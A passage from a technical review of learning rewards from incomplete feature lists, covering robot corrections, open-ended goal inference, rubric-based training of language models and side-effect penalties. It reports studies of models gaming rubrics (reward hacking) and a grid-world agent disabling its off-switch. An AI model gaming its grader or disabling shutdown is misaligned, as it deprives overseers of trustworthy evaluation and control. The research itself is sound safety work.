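If the plant had not been on the list, the laptop would have received the full −3. Including this irrelevant feature therefore makes the robot give some weight to the plant, which the person doesn't care about, and too little to the laptop, which the person does care about.

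Accidental matches become more likely as the list of features grows. Suppose each irrelevant feature favours one of two routes at random every morning. After five mornings, a single irrelevant feature has a 6% chance of matching the person's choices perfectly, either by always favouring the route they chose or by always favouring the other. With twenty irrelevant features, the chance of at least one such match is 72%. After ten mornings it falls to 4%, but a person who corrects a robot by hand may not want to continue for that long.

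This seems to conflict with Milli and colleagues' finding that designers should err on the side of including too many features. Their simulated robot received many orders in a setting with varied choices, and it eventually learned which features to ignore. A household robot, however, may get only one correction in each new arrangement of the desk and add a feature each time, so its feature list can grow as fast as its data.

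### Adding, generalising and masking

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* points out that a feature list can contain irrelevant features or describe a relevant one too narrowly, as well as leave features out. For example, a list may include distance to the laptop when the person worries about all electronic devices. The paper's method, FLEX, lets a person correct the robot in ordinary language and edits the list with three operations.

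- **ADD** asks a language model whether the existing features cover what the person said. If they don't, the model names one new feature and writes code for it.
- **GENERALIZE** asks the model for the intention behind the correction and replaces features that are too narrow. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", distance to the laptop may become distance to electronic devices.
- **MASK** asks, for each feature in turn, whether the reward still needs it, and removes those that it doesn't.

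The operations run in this order so that GENERALIZE can work on a newly added feature and MASK can assess each feature in its final form. Demonstrations then determine the weights. FLEX uses language only to learn which features matter, so it misses the part of a correction such as "Stay even further away from the laptop" that indicates how much a feature matters.

The prompt for GENERALIZE lets the language model generalise only across properties that someone has already listed in the description of the desk, such as "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic" for the laptop. If no listed property records whether a spill would ruin an object, the robot can't form that feature, even if the language model can predict that a spill would ruin paper. The example code in the prompt also averages over all matching objects, so on a desk with four devices, passing over one counts a quarter as much as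 it would if that device were alone.

To find out whether a robot needs all three operations, *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* compared FLEX with other methods on a grid of 9 by 9 cells. In one example, the person says "Don't burn yourself on the stove", and the robot's list contains only distance to the goal and to the fridge. It should add the stove, widen the new feature to all sources of heat and drop the fridge. Three other methods received the same corrections. ALGAE could only add features. Another method asked a language model for an exhaustive list and then masked the irrelevant items. The third let the language model rewrite the list freely in one step. These were the average scores, where 1 is the best possible behaviour:

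| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | Masking an exhaustive list | Free rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalise | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalise | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

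The researchers defined the seven cases by the edits that FLEX can make, so a method that can make only one kind of edit was bound to struggle with most of them. The comparison with free rewriting is more informative because that method used the same language model and could have made every edit. Free rewriting scored 0.99 when the list needed an addition and a removal, but only 0.64 when it needed a single addition. Dividing the work into separate questions made the model more reliable.

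In 105 separate trials of each operation, ADD gave the wrong result in 8.6%, GENERALIZE in 5.7% and MASK in 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one in six corrections would involve at least one error. Some errors may do little harm, since MASK runs last and can remove a feature that ADD should not have proposed.

### Five corrections in a row

The benefit of removing features shows most clearly over a series of corrections. In a second experiment, a simulated arm carried coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball through five stages. Each stage changed the objects on the table and started from the list that the previous one had produced. The coffee sequence went like this:

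1. Only a bowl is on the table. The person mistakenly thinks it matters and tells the robot to go near it, so the robot adds a feature for closeness to the bowl.
2. A laptop appears, and the person says not to spill on it. The robot adds a laptop feature.
3. The bowl and the laptop are in the same place, so one feature pulls the arm towards them and the other pushes it away. The person says to ignore the bowl, and the robot removes that feature.
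4. A phone lies where the laptop is. The robot avoids both, but only because it avoids the laptop, and the person is satisfied.
5. The laptop is gone and the phone remains. The robot carries the coffee too close to the phone, the person objects, and the robot widens its laptop feature to all electronic devices.

At the fourth stage, the robot's list of features is too narrow, but its behaviour doesn't show this. The robot would pass a test that compares its behaviour with the person's wishes, such as ALGAE's check on the trajectory. The gap becomes visible only when two objects that used to lie together are apart.

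FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept a high score across all five stages. The other methods needed more corrections, and their scores fell as the corrections accumulated. According to the paper, these methods collected spurious features, failed to widen earlier features and fitted their rewards too closely to the latest stage. A robot that can only add features would have kept the closeness-to-bowl feature from the first stage permanently and could have limited its influence only through the weights.

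Twelve people then typed a series of five corrections for each of FLEX, ALGAE and the method that masks an exhaustive list. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for doing the task (p = 0.035), understanding what they meant (p = 0.006) and not changing things they hadn't asked it to change (p = 0.047). They also rated it significantly higher than the masking method for understanding what they meant (p = 0.031). The differences in ease of use were not significant.

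The researchers chose the preference for each task instead of having participants teach the robot their own. They showed participants a trajectory that satisfied the preference next to the robot's current one, so participants only had to describe the difference. At home, a person would first have to notice that something was wrong and work out why. Participants watched a simulation because some of the compared methods made the arm move erratically. The researchers later combined the participants' corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence, but nobody corrected a physical robot while it was working.

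### Ignoring a feature without deleting it

Removing a feature can make the feature list incomplete again. If MASK drops the laptop feature by mistake, no later demonstration can restore its weight, and the robot's reward leaves out the laptop, as it did at the start, until someone points out the problem again.

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use a gentler kind of mask. Their reward is a neural network that receives the raw state, such as the positions of the hand, the laptop and the person, along with an instruction. A language model marks each component of the state as relevant (m = 1) or irrelevant (m = 0). The network still sees all of them, but training adds a penalty for every irrelevant component j:

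(1 − mⱼ) × |r(state with component j changed at random) − r(state)|

The penalty is zero if changing the component does not change the reward r. If the language model marks the laptop's position as irrelevant but the demonstrations clearly show that it matters, the network can still learn a reward that depends on the position, incurring some penalty to fit the demonstrations. Setting the component to zero would prevent this.

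In simulations with 40 training preferences and 30 test preferences, training with the masked components deleted took up to 33% more demonstrations to match the penalty's performance, and training without a mask took up to 4.7 times as many. Deletion worked well with perfect masks but poorly with the language model's masks, especially as the number of demonstrations grew and the network could have learned more from the deleted components.

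Vague instructions make errors more likely. When someone says only "Stay away", the language model first compares the demonstration with the shortest path to guess what the person meant. With this step, 71% of the components marked relevant really were relevant, up from 53%, but the mask kept slightly fewer of the truly relevant components (88%, down from 91%). About one relevant component in eight would therefore be lost, which is the more dangerous kind of error for a method that deletes components.

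### New objects under an old reward

A robot can also generalise without editing its features. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) keeps the learned reward fixed and changes how the robot describes a new scene. A language model first infers the person's intention by comparing their demonstrations with other trajectories. When the robot meets an unfamiliar object, the model decides whether it plays the same role as an object from training. If so, the robot evaluates the scene as if the familiar object were in its place. Otherwise, the robot treats the new object as irrelevant.

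In the paper's example, a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. At a later class, the robot can choose from modelling clay, a toothbrush and a washing-up brush. A method that compares appearances may pick the washing-up brush, and one that compares words may pick the toothbrush. GIFT infers that the person wants to pack art supplies and treats the clay like the paintbrush. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, it consistently did better than methods that compare appearances or words.

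The robot's behaviour then depends on the inferred intention. If someone steers coffee around a laptop, the language model might summarise the aim as keeping liquids away from electronics. On the desk with the tablet and the paper sketchbook, the robot would treat the tablet like a laptop and ignore the sketchbook. The demonstrations are equally consistent with wanting to protect anything a spill would ruin, but GIFT uses only one summary, so nothing prompts the robot to ask which aim is right.

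FLEX relies on the same kind of guess when it generalises a feature, and the paper acknowledges that this fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. If someone says "Not over the bowl" because the bowl belonged to their grandmother, the robot may learn to avoid all crockery. Feature traces don't need a language model to guess the reason. If the person starts the arm above that bowl and leads it away a few times, the robot can learn to keep its distance from the bowl without being given the reason.

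## Open-ended goals and grading criteria for language models

A robot can't use a new feature until it has code or training data for measuring it. A learner built on a language model can often skip that step, because its hypotheses about what a person wants can be sentences, such as "a vanilla cake for 12, with no dairy". The model can write such a sentence and judge whether a shopping cart fits it, so nobody has to list the possible sentences in advance. Sentences can also express goals that the Minecraft assistant described earlier couldn't, such as building the north wall first, because that assistant could represent only arrangements of blocks.

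The learner still considers only the sentences that a person or a model has written. Researchers have used this approach in assistants that keep a changing list of a user's goals and in training methods that grade a model's answers against a changing list of criteria.

### Goals that appear during a conversation

In an ordinary assistance game, the person's preferences θ come from a fixed set that both players know. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Open-Universe Assistance Game, which replaces the single θ with a set of goals whose number and content can change at every step. Each goal corresponds to the world states that satisfy it, and the reward is the number of current goals that the present state satisfies.

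The running example is an agent that shops for groceries. The user first asks for cake ingredients, then settles on a vanilla cake for 12, adds "no dairy" after the agent asks a question, and may later name particular brands. Once the cart contains what a goal requires, that goal leaves the set.

The formal reward can express less than the language used to state the goals. A goal stands for a set of states, so "build the north wall first" has no meaning unless the state records the order of building. Counting satisfied goals also gives each one the same weight. Suppose the user wants a cake for 12, no dairy, and particular brands of flour and sugar. A cart with butter and the right brands satisfies three goals, while a dairy-free cart with the wrong brands satisfies two. The first cart scores higher, but a user with a dairy allergy would prefer the second, so the agent would still need to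 learn weights.

### Proposing, pruning and ranking

Exact inference over every possible sentence is intractable, so Ma and colleagues offer an approximate method, GOOD (goals from open-ended dialogue), and "make no claims of optimality or convergence" for it. Language models propose, remove and compare the goals, and choose the agent's actions.

After each round of conversation, GOOD proposes new candidate lists of at most eight goals each. If the user has mentioned 12 guests and no dairy, the model might propose one list with oat milk and vegan butter, one with ordinary butter, and one that adds candles because 12 guests suggest a party. It then removes lists that have become irrelevant, unsafe or repetitive.

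To rank the remaining lists, the model compares them two at a time in the light of the conversation. The more likely list gets two win points and the other gets two loss points. If both seem equally likely, each gets one win point, and if both seem equally unlikely, each gets one loss point. GOOD describes its uncertainty about a list's true win rate with a Beta distribution:

α = win points + 1 and β = loss points + 1

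mean = α / (α + β) and variance = αβ / ((α + β)²(α + β + 1))

By default, the agent acts on a list when the mean is at least 0.85 and the variance is at most 0.02. The oat-milk list meets both thresholds after three straight wins, which give α = 7, β = 1, a mean of 0.875 and a variance of 0.012. With one loss, it would need eight wins. If a list doesn't meet both thresholds, the agent can ask the user more questions.

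The mean is a win rate, not the probability that the list is right. Suppose six cakes seem equally plausible and the model compares every pair. Each cake collects five ties, so α = 6 and β = 1, the mean is 0.857, and all six exceed the threshold. The agent would treat six competing lists as certain even though it cannot tell which cake the user wants.

GOOD also keeps a permanent placeholder for an undefined "other" list, which the model should choose whenever the rival list is unlikely. This is a catch-all hypothesis of the kind Wenmackers and Romeijn discuss, but it has no calculated likelihood, because the model only has to judge that the alternatives look wrong. The placeholder can show that something is missing, but not what it is.

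### What the tests of GOOD measured

Ma and colleagues first tested ranking on its own, with 30 multiple-choice questions. In one version, the candidates were four rewordings of each of the five answers, so the right answer was always among them. Pairwise comparison ranked the right answer first every time. Asking a model directly for the most likely candidate, or for the probability of each, succeeded 56% to 63% of the time.

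In the other version, a model wrote ten candidates from the question alone. Pairwise comparison then succeeded only 33% of the time, no better than asking the model directly (37%). The model could recognise the right answer when it was supplied, but usually didn't end up with it when it had to write the candidates itself. Some of these failures may come from ranking, since ten freely written candidates can be harder to tell apart than rewordings of five fixed answers. These results also come from quiz questions, which are a poor substitute for a person's wishes.

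The main experiments covered grocery shopping, a simulated household robot, and Python programming, which included a few real software problems. A language model played the user by following a written profile and was instructed not to reveal its preferences too quickly. Neither baseline agent kept a list of goals. One saw the whole conversation, and the other saw only a summary. In every domain, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat both baselines on task performance, at a slightly higher cost per round. But GOOD had seven configurations and each baseline had only one, which gave GOOD more chances to match or beat them.

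Language models did most of the judging. As a check, people rated a subset of the shopping carts and robot actions, on a scale converted here to percentages:

| Agent | Grocery, people | Grocery, model | Robot, people | Robot, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation, no goal list | 65 | 76 | 44 | 29 |
| GOOD, pairwise ranking | 75 | 82 | 63 | 76 |
| GOOD, one prompt to pick the best list | 77 | 84 | 62 | 48 |

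People clearly preferred both versions of GOOD to the baseline, which is the best evidence that keeping a list of goals helps. The evidence for using the model as a judge is weaker. Ma and colleagues report correlations of 0.99 and 0.85 between people's judgments and the model's, but each is calculated from just three pairs of averages in one domain. In the robot domain, the gap between the two versions of GOOD was 28 points in the model's judgments and almost zero in people's.

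The grocery scores also depend on a fixed list. One simulated user, Zoe, is allergic to nuts. Required ingredients make up 40% of her cart's score, optional ones 30%, and the absence of forbidden ones the other 30%. A single forbidden item lowers the score for that last part from 10 to 3. A cart with all the required and optional ingredients and a bag of almonds therefore scores 7.9, which rounds to 8 out of 10.

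Because each profile stayed the same throughout the conversation, the experiments tested how well an agent discovers existing preferences. They did not test how well it adapts when a person's goals change.

### A rubric is a list of features

A rubric is a list of written criteria for grading a language model's answers. During training, a second model marks each criterion as met (1) or unmet (0), and the reward is

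R = (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_d f_d) / (sum of the positive weights)

where fᵢ is the mark for criterion i and wᵢ its weight. This is the familiar weighted sum of features, with a sentence in place of each measured quantity. Criteria with negative weights penalise faults.

A rubric can fail because a criterion is missing or too loosely worded. *RubricArmor (2026)* gives an example of each: an answer with an extra factual error that no criterion checks, and an incorrect answer that passes because the criteria are vague.

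*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning (2026)* examines what happens when a model trains on an incomplete rubric but the grading is reliable. In a medical experiment, a panel of three leading language models compared the trained model's answers with those of the original. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it, so the two verdicts conflicted on at least 64% of prompts. The paper attributes the conflict to qualities that the rubric didn't mention, such as factual precision, relevance and conciseness. Ratings by doctors would be stronger evidence than the language models' judgments that the answers got worse.

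### New criteria from pairs of answers

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) adds criteria during training. One of its examples is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that rewards any mention of limewater turning milky. Under this rubric, an answer still gets full marks if it adds an irrelevant fact about solubility, and it gets no credit for adding the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

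OnlineRubrics starts with a human-written rubric for each prompt. At each training step, it takes eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current model and one from an earlier version. Another model looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After merging duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the rubric and grades the answers with the longer list.

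Rezaei and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters on general and expert questions. The table compares win rates on two tests of general answers, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions:

| Training reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
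| Human-written rubric | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| The same, plus a fixed general list | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| The same, plus criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the original model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

Comparing pairs worked better than looking at single answers on all of these measures. The largest gain over the human-written rubric was 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, but it shrinks to between 2.4 and 3.5 points after adjusting for length, so longer answers seem to account for much of it. The remaining gains are modest but fairly consistent.

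The new criteria mostly concerned general virtues, most commonly transparent and reproducible reasoning. Others covered practical advice, clear organisation, causal explanations or honest treatment of uncertainty. Nearly 8% were meant to stop models from gaming the rubric, for example by listing too many details.

Rezaei and colleagues support the method with a proof that the error in each training step is at most a constant times the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. The proof assumes that every listed criterion is genuine and correctly weighted. If the rubric lacks only conciseness, which has a weight of 3, adding it reduces the missing weight to 0. Adding an irrelevant criterion with a weight of 3 instead leaves conciseness missing and introduces a second error of the same size, so the total error in the weights rises to 6.

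Published samples show that this can matter. For a question about making a chemical from glyoxal, the human-written rubric already required glyoxal as the starting material and covered the hazards of each step. One version of OnlineRubrics added more criteria on both points, which increases their weight. For the other version, five of the six criteria shown are about protecting neurons, which is unrelated to the question. This may only be a mistake in preparing the figure, but if such criteria were used in training, they would have rewarded the wrong content.

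### Criteria from reviewers' comments

In OnlineRubrics, a model searches for new criteria. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from comments that reviewers attach to passages in a draft. A model writes an initial rubric that would explain the comments, then uses it to predict what the reviewer would write about each passage. A second model compares each prediction with the real comment, and a third revises the rubric to correct the mismatches. It can add, split, rewrite, merge or delete criteria.

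On a scale from 0 to 10, predictions for new drafts scored 2.90 on average without a rubric, 4.66 with the initial rubric and 4.93 after refinement, so most of the benefit came from the initial rubric. For research proposals, refinement expanded the rubric from five criteria to nine. The new criteria covered problems such as literature reviews that list papers without comparing them, and one recorded what the reviewer praised.

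Yoshida and colleagues also compared the learned rubrics with reference rubrics in six fields. Refinement raised coverage of the reference criteria by an average of 1.17 points out of 10. More than half of the total improvement came from health, where coverage rose by 3.80. Precision, which measures how well a rubric avoids unnecessary criteria, fell by 0.19 on average. It dropped by 1.06 in cybersecurity and 0.72 in education but rose by 1.04 in chemistry. Overall agreement improved in four fields and worsened in two.

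In these six fields, a language model wrote the comments from the reference rubrics, so the experiment tested whether the method could recover the rubrics from those comments. Real reviewers may comment on things that no list contains, which is an advantage of the method because a person can raise a concern that a model would never propose. But Yoshida and colleagues told the model which passages had received comments, and a reviewer who thinks a section on ethics is missing may have no passage to attach that comment to.

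### Rubrics that change along with the model

Several methods from 2026 train the rubric writer together with the model being graded. *EvoRubrics (2026)* trains the two against each other and updates both at every training step. *ARCO (2026)* uses joint training for multi-step agents because each improvement in the agent exposes new kinds of failure. *EvoLM (2026)* uses one model for both roles and needs no human labels.

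These methods differ in how much outside information they receive. ARCO requires the scores for an agent's steps to add up to the observed result of the task, so events outside the rubric can correct the scores. When one model both produces and rewards responses without labels, it may fail to reward the same things that it fails to produce. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models (2026)* warns that rubrics and models that evolve together risk feedback loops, gradual drift in the criteria and dependence on the evaluator.

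The criteria that help training are also not always the ones that matter to people. In the training algorithm that OnlineRubrics uses, the model learns from how each answer's reward compares with the average for the same prompt. If none of the sampled answers meets a criterion, that criterion doesn't change the comparisons, so it has no effect on training, however important it is. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric (2026)* decides whether to update the model or the rubric writer based on how well the rewards separate the answers. This makes training more efficient, but it doesn't test whether the rubric is complete.

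*Rubricon (2026)* looks for gaps in a rubric directly, by extracting the requirements in a prompt and writing a new criterion for each one the rubric doesn't fully enforce. It skips any requirement that every plausible answer would meet, such as answering an English prompt in English. These omissions may become a problem later, because training can change which answers are plausible. Rezaei and colleagues told their model to watch for answers that switch language, and one of the glyoxal criteria forbids switching partway through.

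### What a method never proposes

A sentence can express almost any wish, but each of these methods gets its sentences from a limited source. GOOD relies on the model's suggestions and the user's remarks. OnlineRubrics forbids its model to add criteria from its own knowledge that aren't based on one of the two answers. Rubricon accepts only requirements it can trace to the user's words. These restrictions keep out irrelevant criteria but also exclude some relevant ones.

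OnlineRubrics can reward a quality only after it appears in at least one answer. If 10% of answers have the quality, there is an 81% chance that at least one of 16 answers will have it, but if only 1% do, the chance falls to 15%.

GOOD has no such strict rule, but it is similarly unlikely to guess a rare preference. Suppose the user avoids one brand of flour because the company dismissed their brother. Suppose also that the model writes three new lists per round, and each has a one in a thousand chance of excluding that brand. After 30 rounds, the limit in the experiments, the chance that any list has excluded it is only about 9%. The user can mention the brand at any time, but may not think of it until it appears in the cart.

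At that point, language has an advantage over a fixed list because the user can name the brand and the agent can act on the remark without new code or training. This works only if the user notices the problem. If the cart lists only "flour, 1 kg", the user has no reason to object, and the agent will treat the shopping as a success.

### Evidence for a systematic blind spot

A model may miss a grading criterion by chance or because it consistently overlooks criteria of that kind. If it finds each relevant criterion half the time, independently on each attempt, four attempts together will find about 94% of them on average. Repeating the same search won't find the kinds of criteria it always overlooks, but a different way of searching might.

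Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, found the second pattern. They asked a model to write grading criteria for reviews of legal and business documents, and compared its criteria with experts' rubrics. Generating more criteria in the same way raised coverage by at most 1.5 percentage points. New ways of searching, such as going through each contract clause or following a company's name from one document to another, added 6 to 10 points. With all its searches combined, the system covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria, so different searches can find many of the missing criteria.

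Choosing among the candidates was the harder problem. The best 60 would have preserved the full 87.6%, but the system's top 60 covered only 34.9%. Its ranking favoured criteria that resembled many others, which puts unusual concerns at a disadvantage. In GOOD's quiz, by contrast, ranking was perfect but proposing candidates was weak. Here, the documents contained much of what the experts wanted to check, and the ranking used a simple similarity measure rather than comparisons by a language model. The study had only four test tasks, and the same model wrote the criteria and judged whether they matched the experts'.

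The criteria missing from a rubric are often ones that the request only implies. A walking tour for elderly people, for example, needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the request doesn't mention them. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked experts to write rubrics for 1,147 pairs of answers, using only the instructions. Judges that used their own rubrics were 27% less accurate than judges that used the experts' rubrics, and extra computation brought little improvement. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs in which length, style or faulty reasoning could mislead a judge, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary requests.

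*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria (2026)*, a survey that draws on these results, reports that models' rubrics favour format and length while neglecting task feasibility and safety limits. It also cites work in which rubrics were consistent within one model but differed considerably between models. A second model's rubric may therefore include criteria that the first one's omits.

The overlap between two models' lists of criteria can be used to estimate how many criteria both have missed. Suppose one model finds 40 criteria, the other finds 50, and they have 25 in common. The second model has found 25 of the first one's 40, or 62.5%. If it finds the same share of all criteria, there are 80 in total, and the two models together have found 65. This works only if the models search independently. If similar training leads them to the same 38 criteria, the estimated total falls to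 about 53. The models together would have found 52, so almost nothing would appear to be missing, even if both had overlooked a whole category.

In a more direct test, each user would bring two equally important wishes, a common one, such as avoiding nuts, and one that the task gives no reason to expect, such as avoiding the brother's former employer. Researchers could then record whether the agent listed each wish before the user mentioned it, whether a question elicited it, and whether the final cart satisfied it. If the agent regularly missed the unusual wishes even after extra rounds, the blind spot would be systematic. Researchers should collect the wishes from real people before the conversation starts, because a language model asked to invent unusual ones might produce only those that another language model would think of.

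## Giving the unknown part of the objective a place in the model

A learner can add a missing feature only after someone has noticed that it is missing. Until then, the coffee robot and the shopping agent still have to do their jobs. The second response to an incomplete list is to add a term for whatever the list leaves out and assume a limit on how much harm that term can do. This lets a system act reasonably well in the meantime.

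### Planning for the worst residual

Write the person's reward for a trajectory as

R(τ) = w·φ(τ) + u(τ)

The listed features contribute w·φ(τ), as before. The residual, u(τ), is everything else the person cares about, and the robot doesn't know it. Abbeel and Ng's formula had a leftover term in the same place, but their learner ignored it when choosing what to do. Here the robot takes u(τ) into account when planning, as a practical substitute for the catch-all hypothesis.

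No robot can plan for a residual that might take any value at all. The designer therefore picks a safe default, such as standing still, and a distance d(τ) that measures how much a trajectory changes the world compared with that default. The key assumption is that u changes by at most λ per unit of distance. If all rewards count from the default, so that doing nothing is worth zero, the residual of a plan lies between −λd(τ) and +λd(τ). The plan is then worth at least

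w·φ(τ) − λd(τ)

A cautious robot chooses the plan for which this worst case is best.

Suppose d counts the objects on the desk that a plan might splash or knock over. Plan A gains 5 on the listed features and puts two objects at risk. Plan B is quicker and gains 8, but puts six at risk.

| λ | Worst case of A | Worst case of B | Doing nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 0 | B |
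| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | A |
| 3 | −1 | −10 | 0 | Nothing |

The robot switches from B to A at λ = 0.75 and from A to doing nothing at λ = 2.5. If the designer sets λ high enough, the robot never leaves the person worse off than the default would, whatever the missing feature turns out to be. This guarantee helps little if the default is itself harmful, as when a kitchen robot stands still while a pan burns.

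The residual affects the robot's choice only because the robot is cautious. If the robot instead averaged over all possible residuals, and good ones were as likely as bad ones, u would average zero and the robot would pick B at every λ.

Another cautious rule compares plans by regret, the most that a plan could fall short of the best alternative. If the residual can only do harm, then at λ = 1, A is worth between 3 and 5, and B between 2 and 8. A could fall short by 5, because B might have been worth 8 while A is worth 3. B could fall short by at most 3, so this rule picks B where the worst-case rule picks A. In the tests in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), policies that minimised the greatest possible regret had much lower actual regret than worst-case policies. But the regret rule lacks the worst-case rule's guarantee. At λ = 1.4 it still picks B,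 which could end at −0.4, below doing nothing.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) sorts earlier methods into those that redesign the reward, those that constrain the agent's actions and those that limit its deviation from a baseline. Each kind of method assumes something different about u.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer who writes a reward by hand usually has certain situations in mind, and the reward needs to work only in those. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. They assume that a designer whose true weights are w writes down weights w̃ with probability

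P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

where φ̃ holds the average feature totals of a robot that pursues w̃ in the training environment. Bayes' rule then turns the written weights into probabilities for the true ones. In one approximation, the robot works out how it would behave in training under w̃, pretends that a person gave β demonstrations of that behaviour, and runs ordinary IRL on them.

Suppose a designer tests the coffee robot only on desks without a laptop. The robot has a laptop feature, and the designer leaves its weight at zero. The laptop total is zero in every test, so true weights of −3, 0 and +3 explain the written reward equally well, and the robot can't rule out any of them. The residual is the gap between the true and the written reward, (w − w̃)·φ(τ). It is zero on a desk without a laptop and can lie anywhere from −3 to +3 when the cup passes over a laptop.

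Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that encounters lava for the first time, the case that Dragan describes. The designer's map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the reward favors reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. On the test maps, 5% of the cells are lava. A robot that takes the reward literally drives through the lava, while one that infers the possible true rewards and plans for the worst of them goes around it.

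In that version the robot had an indicator for lava and lacked only its weight. A harder version removed the indicator, and each kind of ground instead produced a noisy pattern across 50 raw measurements. The designer fitted a reward to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target. When the reward was a weighted sum of the raw measurements, the robot avoided lava about as well as before. Lava produced patterns absent from the samples, so weights that penalised those patterns were as likely as the designer's fitted weights. All methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could easily label at least one lava cell as a target.

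The method can thus protect a feature that nobody has named, as long as the robot's measurements record it and a weighted sum of those measurements can express it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method would probably fail if the robot perceived each kind of ground only as a mixture of red, green and blue, because no weighted sum of the three is likely to match what the designer wants.

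Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. The coffee robot with even odds on w = +1 and w = −1 took the lowest route, because a route at height h was worth −h at worst. If the robot measured height from 0.5 instead of from zero, the route at 0.5 would be worth zero under both hypotheses, and the route at 0.2 would be worth −0.3 at worst. The robot would take the higher route, although neither the desk nor the person had changed. In the lava tests, the best reference point was the robot's average behaviour in training. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later version of the method, also lists comparing against baseline features as one way to plan cautiously. In the formula with λ, the safe default is the reference point.

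A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to using the inferred probabilities well.

### Keeping other goals within reach

Some methods need no probabilities over rewards and measure change by what it makes possible or impossible later. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, and the goal that the designer should have written down may be one of them. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, turn this idea into a penalty. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary rewards besides its main reward R. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most that the agent could still collect of auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state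 s, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

This has the same form as the worst-case objective, with d equal to the total change in what the agent could achieve. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as the designer's belief about how wrong R might be.

The auxiliary rewards in their experiments were random numbers attached to states, so they contained no information about what anyone wanted, yet five of them were enough to produce careful behaviour. Turner and colleagues see this as support for the idea that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to increase and decrease together, so that preserving its ability to pursue arbitrary goals usually preserves its ability to pursue the right one.

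They compared several versions of the penalty in five small grid worlds, each with one side effect to avoid:

| Version | Wedging a crate in a corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling its off-switch | Undoing its own rescue of a vase | Blocking a passing pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Avoids | Avoids |
| Full method | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids |
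| Penalises only lost abilities | Avoids | Avoids | Fails | Avoids | Avoids |
| Compares with the starting state | Avoids | Avoids | Fails | Avoids | Fails |
| Compares with never having acted | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids | Fails | Avoids |

An agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. Penalising only lost abilities doesn't discourage this, so the full method also penalises gains. The agent also has to look several steps ahead. In a simplified case with a discount factor of 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch is 250 if the agent compares itself with an agent that someone has already shut down, but only 1 if it looks a single step ahead.

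If λ is too large, the agent does no useful work. In these worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and made every auxiliary reward unattainable, so the agent received 1 − λ for finishing its task. When λ exceeded 1, this reward was negative and the agent never finished.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) derives a similar penalty from the assumption that the person may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. The agent receives a bonus for every future task it could still complete, and it treats all goal states as equally likely tasks. A task that would take n steps is worth γⁿ. At γ = 0.9, a task that involves a vase five steps away is worth 0.59, and breaking the vase reduces this to zero.

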